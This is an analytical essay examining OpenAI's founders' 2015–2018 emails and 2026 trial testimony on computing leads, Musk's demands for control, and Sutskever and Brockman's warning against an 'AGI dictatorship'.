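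Sutskever was certainly asking for more than a balance with Google. By his own reasoning, computing power determined who could make the breakthroughs, so a laboratory with an overwhelming advantage in chips should expect an overwhelming advantage in AI. The exclusive contract was essential to this because, if hardware really improved tenfold every year, a chip ten times better than Google's would give OpenAI a lead of only about a year, unless Google could not get anything like it.

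But Sutskever was writing about getting enough computing power to build AGI, to a man whose money he needed, and people asking for money tend to exaggerate what it will achieve. He did not discuss what OpenAI would do to anyone with such a lead, or whether anyone could resist it. A lead that depends on computing power can also disappear if the chips arrive late or the competitor finds a better algorithm.

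Sutskever came closest to describing what the lead was for when he wrote that, with enough funding, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He may have meant only that the first AGI should come from people who cared about safety, in an organization that did not exist to make money. Or he may have been using "initial conditions" as physicists do. The initial conditions of a physical system can determine everything it does afterward, so on this reading whoever built the first AGI would shape the long-term future for everyone else. His email fits both readings, and on either one he wanted OpenAI to choose those conditions.

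### Would governments have a say?

The founders did not assume that a laboratory would keep AGI to itself forever. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course.

Brockman answered "100% agreed" and listed three stages for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit working on AI and hardware in 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". He did not say which government, though the context strongly suggests the American one. OpenAI blacked out the paragraph after the list, which might explain more.

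Brockman was probably thinking of security. If Chinese spies were after OpenAI's work, a state could protect it far better than a nonprofit with a few dozen employees could. Handing AGI to a government would have taken it out of the founders' hands, which counts against the idea that they planned to keep ultimate power for themselves. But it would not have spread that power very widely. A government already has an army and police, and if it also had sole control of AGI, nobody would be in a good position to resist it.

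A proposal called the "countries plan" became public in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarizes the magazine's account. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Brockman reportedly responded by suggesting that OpenAI could make money from the rivalry between major powers, including China and Russia, possibly by getting them to bid against each other. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* dates the plan to 2017.

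Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a "prisoner's dilemma". Every government might prefer that nobody paid OpenAI, but none could risk being the one that refused. Clark said this made not funding OpenAI "kind of dangerous".

OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said people had merely "batted around" ideas about encouraging cooperation between nations. *The New Yorker* said it had reviewed documents from the time, that executives liked the plan, and that OpenAI dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but the magazine did not rely on him alone. People at OpenAI probably discussed something of the kind, but it is less certain how serious they were.

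Nothing in the founders' published emails connects the countries plan with Brockman's "government project", though the two are easy to confuse. In the July exchange, he and Musk worried about China getting OpenAI's technology, whereas the countries plan would have made China a customer. The sales pitch relied on governments being afraid of being left without advanced AI, so if Brockman proposed the plan, he was at least thinking about the power a decisive lead would give. OpenAI would have sold that power to the highest bidder.

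### Musk's "counterweight"

The 2017 talks collapsed in September, and by January 2018 the founders were looking for money again. One idea, which Musk rejected, was an initial coin offering (ICO), in which OpenAI would have sold digital tokens to the public.

On 31 January Musk received a chart from Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team whom he had hired away to lead Tesla's computer vision work. It showed how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the chart to the other founders less than an hour later. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". He saw only two solutions: a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, or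 perhaps both together.

A count of conference papers is weak evidence that failure was certain. Karpathy himself called it an imperfect measure, and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage people to write papers. Brockman preferred to count working systems, and he saw two major demonstrations in five years, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, whose program had beaten top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2.

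Karpathy made a better case that night in an email, which *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces in full. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and Google's parent company could easily afford that with roughly $20 billion in annual profit. Like Sutskever, Karpathy suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI, and he thought it might be sufficient. Google could almost immediately copy any new algorithm that OpenAI published and run it at a larger scale. A small lab doing open research might therefore "be making things worse" by helping Google for free.

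Karpathy then considered how OpenAI could get enough money. He thought that becoming a for-profit and building a product would distract it from research, and that investors might push it in the wrong direction. He ruled out funding from Apple or Amazon because they had the wrong company culture. That left Tesla, which already had a supply chain and cars with computers and permanent internet connections. He thought OpenAI's researchers could help Tesla finish full self-driving in two to three years, after which it would sell many more cars and trucks and use the profits to pay for AI research. He saw no other way to reach "Google-scale capital within a decade".

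The argument about copying is strong, and it applied to OpenAI whether or not Tesla was the solution. The argument for Tesla is weaker because it depended on self-driving cars arriving on schedule, and because Karpathy worked for Tesla and was writing to Musk, who ran it.

Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that Karpathy was "exactly right". He thought that even with Tesla, the probability of being "a counterweight to Google" was small, though not zero. In November, he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as an "effective counterweight" and would try through Tesla instead. He hoped for "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

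In these messages Musk was asking for a counterweight strong enough to stop Google from having AGI alone. That required OpenAI to keep pace with Google, but not to overtake it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, made him sound more ambitious at trial. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Savitt told jurors that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the AI race with Google. Musk certainly wanted to beat DeepMind in 2016, when he was raising salaries, but by 2018 he was writing as if staying in the race would be an achievement.

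Musk's behavior toward OpenAI makes it harder to believe that he only wanted a counterweight to Google. In February 2018, around the time he left the board, he told Zilis that he would "actively try" to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being "a serious force if I focus on Tesla AI". Someone who simply wanted more rivals to Google would have welcomed both OpenAI and Tesla. Musk may have believed that OpenAI would fail anyway, so that taking its researchers did no harm. But his message implied that OpenAI's prospects depended partly on where he put his own effort, and he was choosing to put it into a company he ran.

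Brockman's testimony also supports this. The Verge's trial update *Open AI's direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026) reports his saying that Musk, on leaving OpenAI, told him the most important thing was to have a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. By Brockman's account, Musk also said he would keep the AGI work at Tesla secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". Brockman was a defendant, but the first part of his account matches what Musk wrote to Newell. If the second part is also accurate, Musk's counterweight would have been a Tesla project kept secret from its shareholders.

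On 26 December 2018 Musk gave his lowest estimate of the probability that OpenAI would be "relevant to DeepMind/Google" without a dramatic change in execution and resources: "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX.

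Musk was estimating OpenAI's chance of being relevant, a much lower standard than being first. Altman did not dispute that standard. He asked to meet to discuss raising the percentage, said that OpenAI had a good plan but was not executing quickly enough, and added, "None of us want to be Bezos here!" Musk answered that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight" and that Altman was underestimating his competitors.

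### Brockman's limit on racing

In his reply to the "certain failure" email, Brockman gave the only clear statement in these exchanges of when OpenAI should be willing to lose. He wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with its own chips and a massive data center, and to put more effort into keeping AI safe and under control. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He said OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook and that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

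The Cold War slogan "Better red than dead" meant that living under communism would be better than dying in a nuclear war. In Brockman's version, it would be better for somebody else to win than for two laboratories to cut so many corners that neither could control what it built. This put an important limit on the aim of being first. Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and to help it instead.

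Reputation was one of Brockman's reasons for the rule. He put it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he described as OpenAI's "biggest tool", and he wrote that OpenAI needed to "communicate" the outlook. He could still have sincerely believed in the principle while noticing that it helped with recruiting.

The rule leaves room for a decisive lead. Brockman rejected a close finish, and being far ahead is one way to avoid one. A laboratory with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still win. He also thought that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years, which gave him a good reason to want it in front with time to spare.

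### Which aims did each founder put in writing?

| | Being first | Keeping pace | A decisive lead | Deciding how people use AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | "Create the first general AI" (June 2015) | Wants to raise Musk's 0% estimate (December 2018) | Nothing explicit | Board of five (June 2015); "second key" (October 2015) |
| Musk | Agrees to Altman's plan (June 2015) | "Counterweight to Google" (February and November 2018) | Nothing explicit | Agrees to the board of five (June 2015) |
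| Sutskever | "Best AI results each year" (July 2017) | Chips to put OpenAI almost level with Google (July 2017) | "Overwhelming hardware advantage" (July 2017) | "Setting the initial conditions" (July 2017) |
| Brockman | Wants to build safe AGI, but not at any cost (January 2018) | Many agents with similar capabilities (March 2016) | Nothing explicit, but helps pursue Cerebras (July 2017) | "Government project" (July 2017) |

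None of the four wrote that OpenAI should become too powerful for anyone to resist. Sutskever came closest, but he was describing chips. Musk was furthest from this position in his 2018 messages, although he had asked for extensive control over OpenAI a few months earlier, when he still thought it might succeed.

In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman explained the gap to Musk. They said they had been "careless" about what control of AGI would mean for the world, because thinking about success had seemed "so hubristic" that they had not seriously considered its implications. This explanation fits the July email, in which Sutskever projected the number of GPUs, the cost of the hardware and the size of the staff for January 2020, but wrote almost nothing about what would happen after OpenAI built AGI.

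## How much control did Musk ask for in 2017?

Sutskever and Brockman had given some thought to the question of control before they told Musk they had been careless. More than three weeks earlier, they had spent part of a weekend telling Zilis what still bothered them about the company Musk wanted to run. She turned the conversation into seven unanswered questions and emailed them to him just after midnight on 28 August 2017.

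### What the others wanted in August

By then Musk's side had made clear that he wanted to be in charge. That month Zilis wrote to Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, that "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely". She added that Brockman "100% doesn't want to run it", according to The Verge, which lists the email as Exhibit 646.

According to Zilis's notes (Exhibit 152), Sutskever and Brockman would not give up their demand for an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. The agreement had to guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after two to three years, whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in the meantime.

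Until then, they were willing to let Musk run nearly everything. Zilis thought they would accept "near full control" if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, or less control if he spent less time. They feared that a busy Musk with full control would not know enough to make the right decisions. They asked about an emergency override for cases in which everyone else disagreed with him, and suggested giving it to a broader board than just the three of them.

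The time limit makes sense given Sutskever's July forecast that AGI was at least six years away. If nobody could build AGI before 2023, Musk could run the company until 2020 without controlling an AGI. The plan would fail if AGI came much sooner than Sutskever expected, or if Musk did not step back on time.

The remaining questions were mostly about money. Sutskever and Brockman wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, because they thought the data center alone would cost $100 million. Brockman was still "instinctually anchored" on equal shares for the founders, and Zilis told Musk that she disagreed with Brockman.

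Musk replied seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company." He did not say which of the seven points annoyed him, and the talks continued.

### Shares

On 4 September, Brockman and Zilis exchanged texts about a new proposal under which Musk would always get three board seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more, and the board would hold all the power. One of them wrote that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent of the company.

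OpenAI's December 2024 post attributes that line to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. Zilis probably wrote it. Earlier in the exchange, the same person guesses that Musk had meant to include "your overrule provision". The override was Sutskever and Brockman's idea, so "your" makes sense if Zilis was writing to Brockman, but not if Brockman was writing to Zilis. If Zilis did write the line, it is better evidence, because it came from Musk's go-between rather than from someone bargaining against him.

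If OpenAI has the speakers right, Brockman asked what power the shares would carry if the board decided everything. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, so someone with more than half the votes can usually choose the whole board. The proposal avoided this by reserving seats for particular groups. But Zilis replied that the key question was when, if ever, the company would switch to a "traditional board". If Musk still had a majority of the voting shares then, he could have regained any control he had given up.

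Exhibit 153, an email that Birchall sent Musk that month, has the most exact figures. It contains a table of who would own what:

- Musk, 51.20 percent;
- Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, 11.01 percent each.

That left 15.77 percent, with shares set aside for employees. Birchall described the table as the one that "Ilya and Greg are proposing", so by then at least two of the other founders were offering Musk a majority. They may have done so only because he had refused anything less.

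Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk's early figure was 90 percent and that it "then softened, but it always was a majority", according to CTV News. No published message from 2017 contains the 90 percent figure, but Zilis's August notes suggest that Musk's share had been well above 51 percent. She thought Sutskever and Brockman would each settle for slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake. If the other three had each held exactly a tenth of it, and employees had the same 15.77 percent, Musk would have owned about 65 percent. In the September table, each of the three had more than a fifth of Musk's stake, so they had bargained him down considerably.

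Brockman and Sutskever did not get everything they asked for. In another September exchange, Exhibit 679, they sent Musk a share table for approval, with a note about how much each founder could invest. Musk answered, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this." The Verge does not say whether this was the same table.

### Seats on the board

Sutskever then offered Musk three board seats, with one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. Musk replied at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September that he should have the right to appoint four. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly".

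The extra seat matters because four seats out of seven would have let Musk outvote the other three. With three out of six, he could have blocked any decision, since a tied vote fails, but he would have needed one of the other three to get anything approved.

Musk wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or probably 16 if it turned out to be "deciding the fate of the world". He would keep four seats throughout. The new directors would include one for each new lead investor or ally, and independent members with no link to an investor. All but one of the existing directors would have to approve each appointment.

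| Directors | Musk's seats | Musk's share of the votes | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Sutskever's offer) | 3 | 50% | Not specified |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

On these numbers, Musk was right that his control could change quickly. He would have lost his majority as soon as an eighth director joined. With 16 directors, he would have had a quarter of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level", and the formula in the texts of 4 September would have given him the same share. So the two sides were close on how much control Musk should end up with. The extra seat affected how much he would start with, and whether anyone could make him give it up.

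The rule for adding directors made that doubtful. On a board of seven, a new director needed six votes, so any two directors could block one. Musk's four appointees could therefore have preserved his majority indefinitely by refusing to admit an eighth director. This is an inference from the terms. Musk did not write that he meant to do this, and he may not have noticed that he could. He also wrote that he did not expect to fill his seats immediately, and he would have needed to fill at least two of them to block anyone.

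Any two of the other three could also have used the rule to block a director who was too friendly to Musk. That would not have helped them much, because they needed the board to grow. Musk would have kept control if it stayed at seven. They also could not have removed his appointees, because the email required the same near-unanimity to remove a director.

Even on a board of 16, Musk would have had more influence than his quarter of the votes suggests. Nine of the directors would have been newcomers, and his appointees could have vetoed any of them. Musk also counted on the other founders' support, writing that "we would have 7/16 votes". He thought that if everybody else opposed them, "we should probably lose".

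Musk's email reserved no seats for the nonprofit. In notes of a call that month, he says the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", but the terms he sent Sutskever would have given it no vote of its own.

OpenAI has described Musk's demands more harshly over time. In March 2024 it wrote that he wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO", as Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported. By December it had changed "initial board control" to "absolute control". The March wording is closer to what Musk asked for in the email, but "absolute control" fairly describes what he could have kept if he had not let the board grow, at least until he lost his right to appoint four directors.

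### Musk's case for control

Musk had supplied most of OpenAI's money and expected to put in much more. He testified that his share of the new company should reflect this, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman recalled Musk also saying, "If I make one tweet about this, it's instantly worth a ton," according to The American Bazaar. Altman accepted that Musk was offering a lot of money and "brand value", but thought the proposed split gave Brockman and Sutskever too little credit for their work.

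Musk's donations also gave him leverage. In late August, Birchall told him that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly donation of $5 million and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk said yes, so he was withholding his largest regular gift while the others negotiated with him. Bloomberg reports that he still paid the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020.

By OpenAI's account, Musk also said on a call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. A 51.20 percent stake would have been worth that much once the company was worth about $156 billion, if the stake had not been diluted. Needing the money does not explain why he wanted board seats, because non-voting shares could have funded the city without giving him control of OpenAI.

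Musk's better argument was that his control would not last. He told jurors that he expected his majority to shrink quickly as new investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). When a company sells new shares, existing owners who buy none end up with a smaller percentage. If new investors had received just 2.5 percent of the company, Musk's stake would have fallen from 51.20 percent to 49.92 percent. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computers, and investors who put in that much money usually want a say in how the company spends it.

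However, Musk could have slowed this down, because he would have controlled the board, which normally has to approve the sale of new shares. He could also have bought many of the new shares himself. His forecast may have been sincere, but he was asking the others to rely on it without a deadline.

Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. This was probably the most important disagreement, since in August Sutskever and Brockman had been ready to accept nearly full control for two or three years in return for a firm guarantee that it would end. Musk's September email gives no date for giving up control. If Altman's account is accurate, Musk was asking them to trust him on the one point they had called non-negotiable.

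Altman told the court he believed that Musk "wanted to have long-term control" and would have had it under the structure he wanted. According to Quartz (2026), Altman's reasons were that Musk did not trust other people with important decisions and had made it a rule to work only on ventures he controlled. OpenAI's January 2026 post similarly says Musk explained that he had been burned in the past by not having full control. That is an understandable reason for wanting control, but it would still have applied after three years.

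Musk also argued that the details hardly mattered. In his experience, good boards were "rational and reasonable", and there was "basically never a real hardcore battle" in which one vote decided the result. That may well be true of most boards, but if one vote almost never matters, Musk had little reason to insist on a fourth seat. OpenAI's board had such a battle in 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later after employees protested, so votes matter in a crisis but may not settle it.

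Besides the shares and the board seats, Musk wanted to be chief executive. Brockman testified that at one meeting Musk at first seemed open to Altman having the job, but in the end said that "people needed to know he was in charge" (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Brockman and Sutskever had written much the same in the 2017 email that ended the talks, so Brockman did not invent this for the trial.

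Musk testified that the others went back on what they had agreed and really wanted as many shares as possible. He had some reason to think they had a deal. He ended his 13 September email by saying he had "a really good feeling about this", and two days later the new company legally existed. Birchall had set it up on Musk's instructions as a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI admits that it "came close to accepting" his terms. But Musk knew Altman had not yet agreed. In a text that month about creating the company, he told Zilis and others, "Still no word from Sam Altman btw."

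### "What happens when you die?"

Sutskever and Brockman's August demand was meant to apply no matter what happened to them or Altman. At some point in the talks, someone also asked about Musk's death. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that when the founders discussed succession, Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI".

Altman gave a fuller account under oath on 12 May 2026. He described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk, "If you have control, what happens when you die?" As Altman remembered it, Musk replied that he had not "thought about it a ton" but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Fortune (2026) quotes Altman's account of the reply slightly differently, as maybe "control of OpenAI should pass to my children".

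Both accounts come from OpenAI's side of the lawsuit, more than eight years after the conversation. Bloomberg's report of Altman's testimony includes no response from Musk about his children. Even in Altman's account, Musk was thinking aloud about a question he had not considered, not demanding an inheritance clause. OpenAI's shorter version, which mentions the children "controlling AGI", makes the remark seem more deliberate.

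Still, the question exposed a real problem with the terms. Under the terms in Musk's email, investors who held a certain class of shares could appoint four directors, and he expected to own a large majority of that class. Shares normally pass to the owner's heirs, so without a rule against it, his children could have inherited the right to choose four directors, a majority if the board still had seven members. Musk's answer, if he gave it, roughly matched that outcome.

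### Altman's compromise

Jurors also saw an email from Altman. The Verge's trial update *A particularly “hair-raising moment” for Altman was a succession plan from Musk* quotes him as writing, "I desperately want to see this work with Elon", though he was "worried about control". He did not think "any one person should have control of the world's first AGI", but he was open to creative structures, such as letting Musk have control until the company reached a certain milestone.

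The Verge gives neither the date nor the recipient of Altman's email. Altman was probably not writing to Musk, since he mentions him in the third person. His hope of making things "work with Elon" suggests he wrote it during the 2017 talks, before they collapsed on 20 September. Without a date, it is unclear whether Altman came to this view before Sutskever and Brockman did or picked it up from them.

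It does support his later testimony that he objected to one-person control at the time. He also had a personal reason to object, since he and Musk both wanted to be chief executive. His position was close to the one in Zilis's notes, that Musk could be in charge for a while but not when AGI arrived.

Unlike a limit of two or three years, a milestone still works if AGI arrives early. But someone has to decide when the company has reached it. People still disagree about what counts as AGI, and even a simpler milestone would leave room for argument. If the board decided, and Musk still had four of its seven votes, he would have decided when his own control should end.

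## Why did Sutskever and Brockman warn of an "AGI dictatorship"?

The terms Musk sent on 13 September 2017 set no date for him to give up control, but Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted them. On 19 September they were weighing what they called their "final commitment", which came with a non-solicit agreement (usually a promise not to recruit colleagues away after leaving). They wrote that they then realized they had made a mistake. The next afternoon, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed "Greg & Ilya".

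The full email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, which copied it from the court record. It has one part for Musk, one for Altman and one about Sutskever and Brockman's own failings. They said they had kept quiet because they feared damaging the relationship or losing both men as partners. They still hoped to work with Musk, and they asked for all four founders to meet that day.

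### The argument against the deal

The part addressed to Musk is short and leaves some steps unstated. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. If OpenAI builds AGI, whoever controls the company will control the AGI.
2. The proposed deal gives Musk a path to absolute control of the company.
3. Musk says he does not want to control the final AGI, but what he intends now will not bind him later.
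4. Sutskever and Brockman could not restrain him by leaving, because a company close to AGI would no longer depend on them.
5. The founders could create some other structure that avoids the danger.
6. So they should not accept this deal.

Sutskever and Brockman objected to a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They were not accusing Musk of planning to become one, so sincere intentions alone could not answer their objection. He had to show that the deal would not give him that power, or that nobody could design a safer one.

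### From a company to the world

A company's directors normally decide who may use what it builds, so control of OpenAI would probably have meant control of its AGI. But a government might have taken over the project, as Brockman had suggested in July, or the AI might not have obeyed anyone, which would have been worse than a dictatorship.

The larger gap in their argument is the step from controlling an AGI to being a dictator. If several laboratories had AGI of similar strength, the owner of one would be extremely powerful, but the others could still resist him. The word "dictator" fits only if AGI gives its owner a decisive lead. Sutskever and Brockman seem to have assumed that it would, and they gave no reason. They wrote that if the project succeeded, these talks would turn out to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen".

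But even a modest chance that AGI would give one man that much power is a good reason to refuse a deal, as long as refusing does little harm.

Sutskever and Brockman were right that the deal would have given Musk a "path" to control. He could have used his four seats to keep a board majority for as long as he liked, or he could have let the board grow until he lost it.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, attacked this part of the argument at trial. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that he asked Brockman whether Musk was really the man who "wanted to be the AI tyrant", and suggested that Musk had only wanted a board, run in a way that Brockman was too inexperienced to recognize. Brockman agreed that he had been new to corporate governance but maintained that there was never a real plan for Musk to give up control. That claim is slightly unfair to Musk,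 who had written down a rough plan for a bigger board, though without a deadline.

### Would Musk have kept control?

Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought his behavior in the talks suggested that he did. As an example, they cited his statement that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated being a chief executive.

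The example is suggestive but weak. Musk may have believed that investors and recruits would want one famous person at the top, especially when Altman wanted the job too. Wanting to be seen running a start-up in 2017 is also different from refusing to give up control of an AGI years later. But he insisted on a job he claimed to dislike, so he must have valued what came with it.

Musk's later conduct supports their suspicion better than the example does. Brockman testified that Musk later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget of a billion dollars a year (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Musk already ran Tesla, so he would again have been in charge.

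The same concern would apply whatever Musk's character, because people can change their minds about power once they have it, and someone who secretly meant to keep it would make the same promises as someone who didn't. Sutskever gave a related reason for caution in testimony on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He said that the person in charge of AGI would most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that it would be like choosing between politicians. He thought a saint might end up in charge, but that it would be very hard.

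If he is right, the people who end up in control will tend to be those who worked hardest to get it, and their good intentions deserve less trust than most people's. But he also talked as though one person would be in charge of AGI, an outcome he had wanted to prevent in 2017. He may have become more pessimistic, but he compared that person to a head of state, and many heads of state answer to courts and voters.

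### Could the staff have stopped him by leaving?

Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. That was reasonable in 2017, when OpenAI was a small laboratory with few chips and its main asset was its researchers. Sutskever and Brockman replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". By then, anyone who left would be leaving behind the company's data center, code and trained models.

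The non-solicit agreement would have weakened the threat further if it kept them from taking colleagues with them. They did not make this connection in the email, but they were considering the agreement when they changed their minds.

OpenAI's later history complicates this part of their case. After the board removed Altman in November 2023, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, according to Sutskever's deposition. One individual apparently still mattered a great deal when the company was much closer to AGI than it had been in 2017. Sutskever, who had voted with the board, testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

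But a threat by hundreds of people to leave together is much stronger than a threat by two. The staff also used their power to bring a chief executive back, which doesn't prove they could have restrained one. And the threat would lose most of its force against a company that had AGI, since AGI could do much of the departing researchers' work.

### The structure they did not name

Sutskever and Brockman wrote that "we can create some other structure that avoids this possibility". They did not describe that structure, but their case for refusing the deal depends heavily on it, because if every workable company needed one person with final control, turning Musk down would only have changed who that person was.

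Sutskever and Brockman had an alternative in mind at least in August, when they asked for a guarantee that Musk's control would end after two to three years. Altman's idea of a milestone was another option. They could also keep the nonprofit, which was short of money.

Sutskever and Brockman left out of their argument that refusing Musk could lose them his funding. They told him that joining forces would give them the best chance of success, so losing him would make it more likely that DeepMind reached AGI first. If they feared a dictatorship under Hassabis as well as one under Musk, they needed to weigh the risk that Musk would keep control of a successful OpenAI against the risk that OpenAI would fail without him. They probably hoped to avoid the choice by persuading him to accept better terms.

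Sutskever and Brockman also offered to give up their equity and personal control and "make ourselves easily firable" to keep working with Musk. This would have made him harder to restrain, since he could easily have fired a chief scientist who opposed him. The offer may have been mostly politeness. Lopatto, who followed the trial for The Verge, noticed that the pair's emails to Musk began with glowing compliments and at times read like groveling.

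A smaller concern was that if the founders bought Cerebras, the chip start-up, the purchase would go through Tesla. They asked why OpenAI could not buy it directly, and wrote that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. Sutskever had argued in July that exclusive access to Cerebras chips would put OpenAI far ahead. If Tesla owned Cerebras, that lead would have depended on Tesla's goodwill, even if OpenAI's own board were perfectly balanced.

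### The same standard for Hassabis and Musk

Sutskever and Brockman's best argument in the email is an appeal to consistency. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis could create one, and they agreed with him. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

This was hard for Musk to answer. He could say he was more trustworthy than Hassabis, but Hassabis could say the same. The founders had no evidence that Hassabis was planning anything, but they feared what his position might let him do. If that fear justified starting a rival laboratory, it also justified objecting to Musk's terms. Musk could fairly have replied that his control would be temporary, but then he needed to offer the guarantee they had asked for in August.

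An appeal to consistency can show only that if Musk's fear of Hassabis was justified, so was the fear of Musk. Somebody who thought the first fear was exaggerated could dismiss the second for the same reason. The standard also applies to everyone else, including Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. It rules out putting any one person in a position to become a dictator, however decent he seems.

### Altman's motives and their own

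Sutskever and Brockman's questions for Altman were about his motives. They wrote that they had not been able to trust his judgment fully "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity a system is trained to minimize, so they meant that they could not tell what he was really after. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals, which they did not specify.

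Sutskever and Brockman still thought Altman had protected OpenAI from Musk. They called him "a genuine counterbalance" and said they had been much worse at resisting Musk. They admitted that in these talks they had been willing to ignore the question of who would control AGI in the long run, whereas Altman "stood his ground". The Verge describes the email as showing Musk and Altman essentially on one side and Brockman and Sutskever on the other. That fits whom the two were criticizing, but on the question of control they placed Altman against Musk, which supports what Altman later told the court.

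Sutskever's doubts about Altman either lasted or came back. In 2023 he thought the board should dismiss Altman, and he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". In his deposition, Sutskever conceded that much of the memo came from Mira Murati, then a senior executive, and that he had not checked it with others. His 2017 complaint was about his own dealings with Altman, so it did not rely on secondhand claims.

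Sutskever and Brockman also criticized themselves for letting the idea of a financial return in two to three years drive their decisions. "This is why we didn't push on the control," they wrote. They had thought their equity was good enough. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

Brockman's journal supports this. In August 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?", as Local News Matters reported from the trial. The 11 percent stake he was discussing that September would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. He told the jury that a sum like $1 billion would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

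The talk of dictatorship probably reflected a real worry and was not just a bargaining tactic. Musk's side has argued that the others were after money, and they admitted that money had kept them quiet, but speaking up put their shares at risk. Brockman also raised the question of Musk's power in his private journal, where he was not writing for Musk or a jury. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes him on whether they wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". He then listed Musk's advantages, including fame, resources and intelligence, and was clearly tempted to accept Musk's control despite the worry.

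Sutskever saw early on that Musk's funding would make him hard to resist, though at that point he was worried about working conditions rather than wider dangers. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026) reports texts in which Sutskever told Brockman he worried that Musk might visit for half a day a week and make the laboratory a stressful place to work. "And since he'll be bankrolling it, itll be hard to stop it," he wrote.

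### The replies

Musk answered at 2:17, nine minutes after Sutskever sent the email. "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," he wrote. He told them to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. He ended with "Discussions are over". At 3:08 he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

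Musk did not respond to the argument about dictatorship, and his anger is little evidence of whether the argument was right. He had been bargaining for weeks, thought the talks were going well and had already created the new company, so anyone in his position might have been furious. He also did not insist on control of a for-profit, since one of the two options he gave the other founders was to continue without one.

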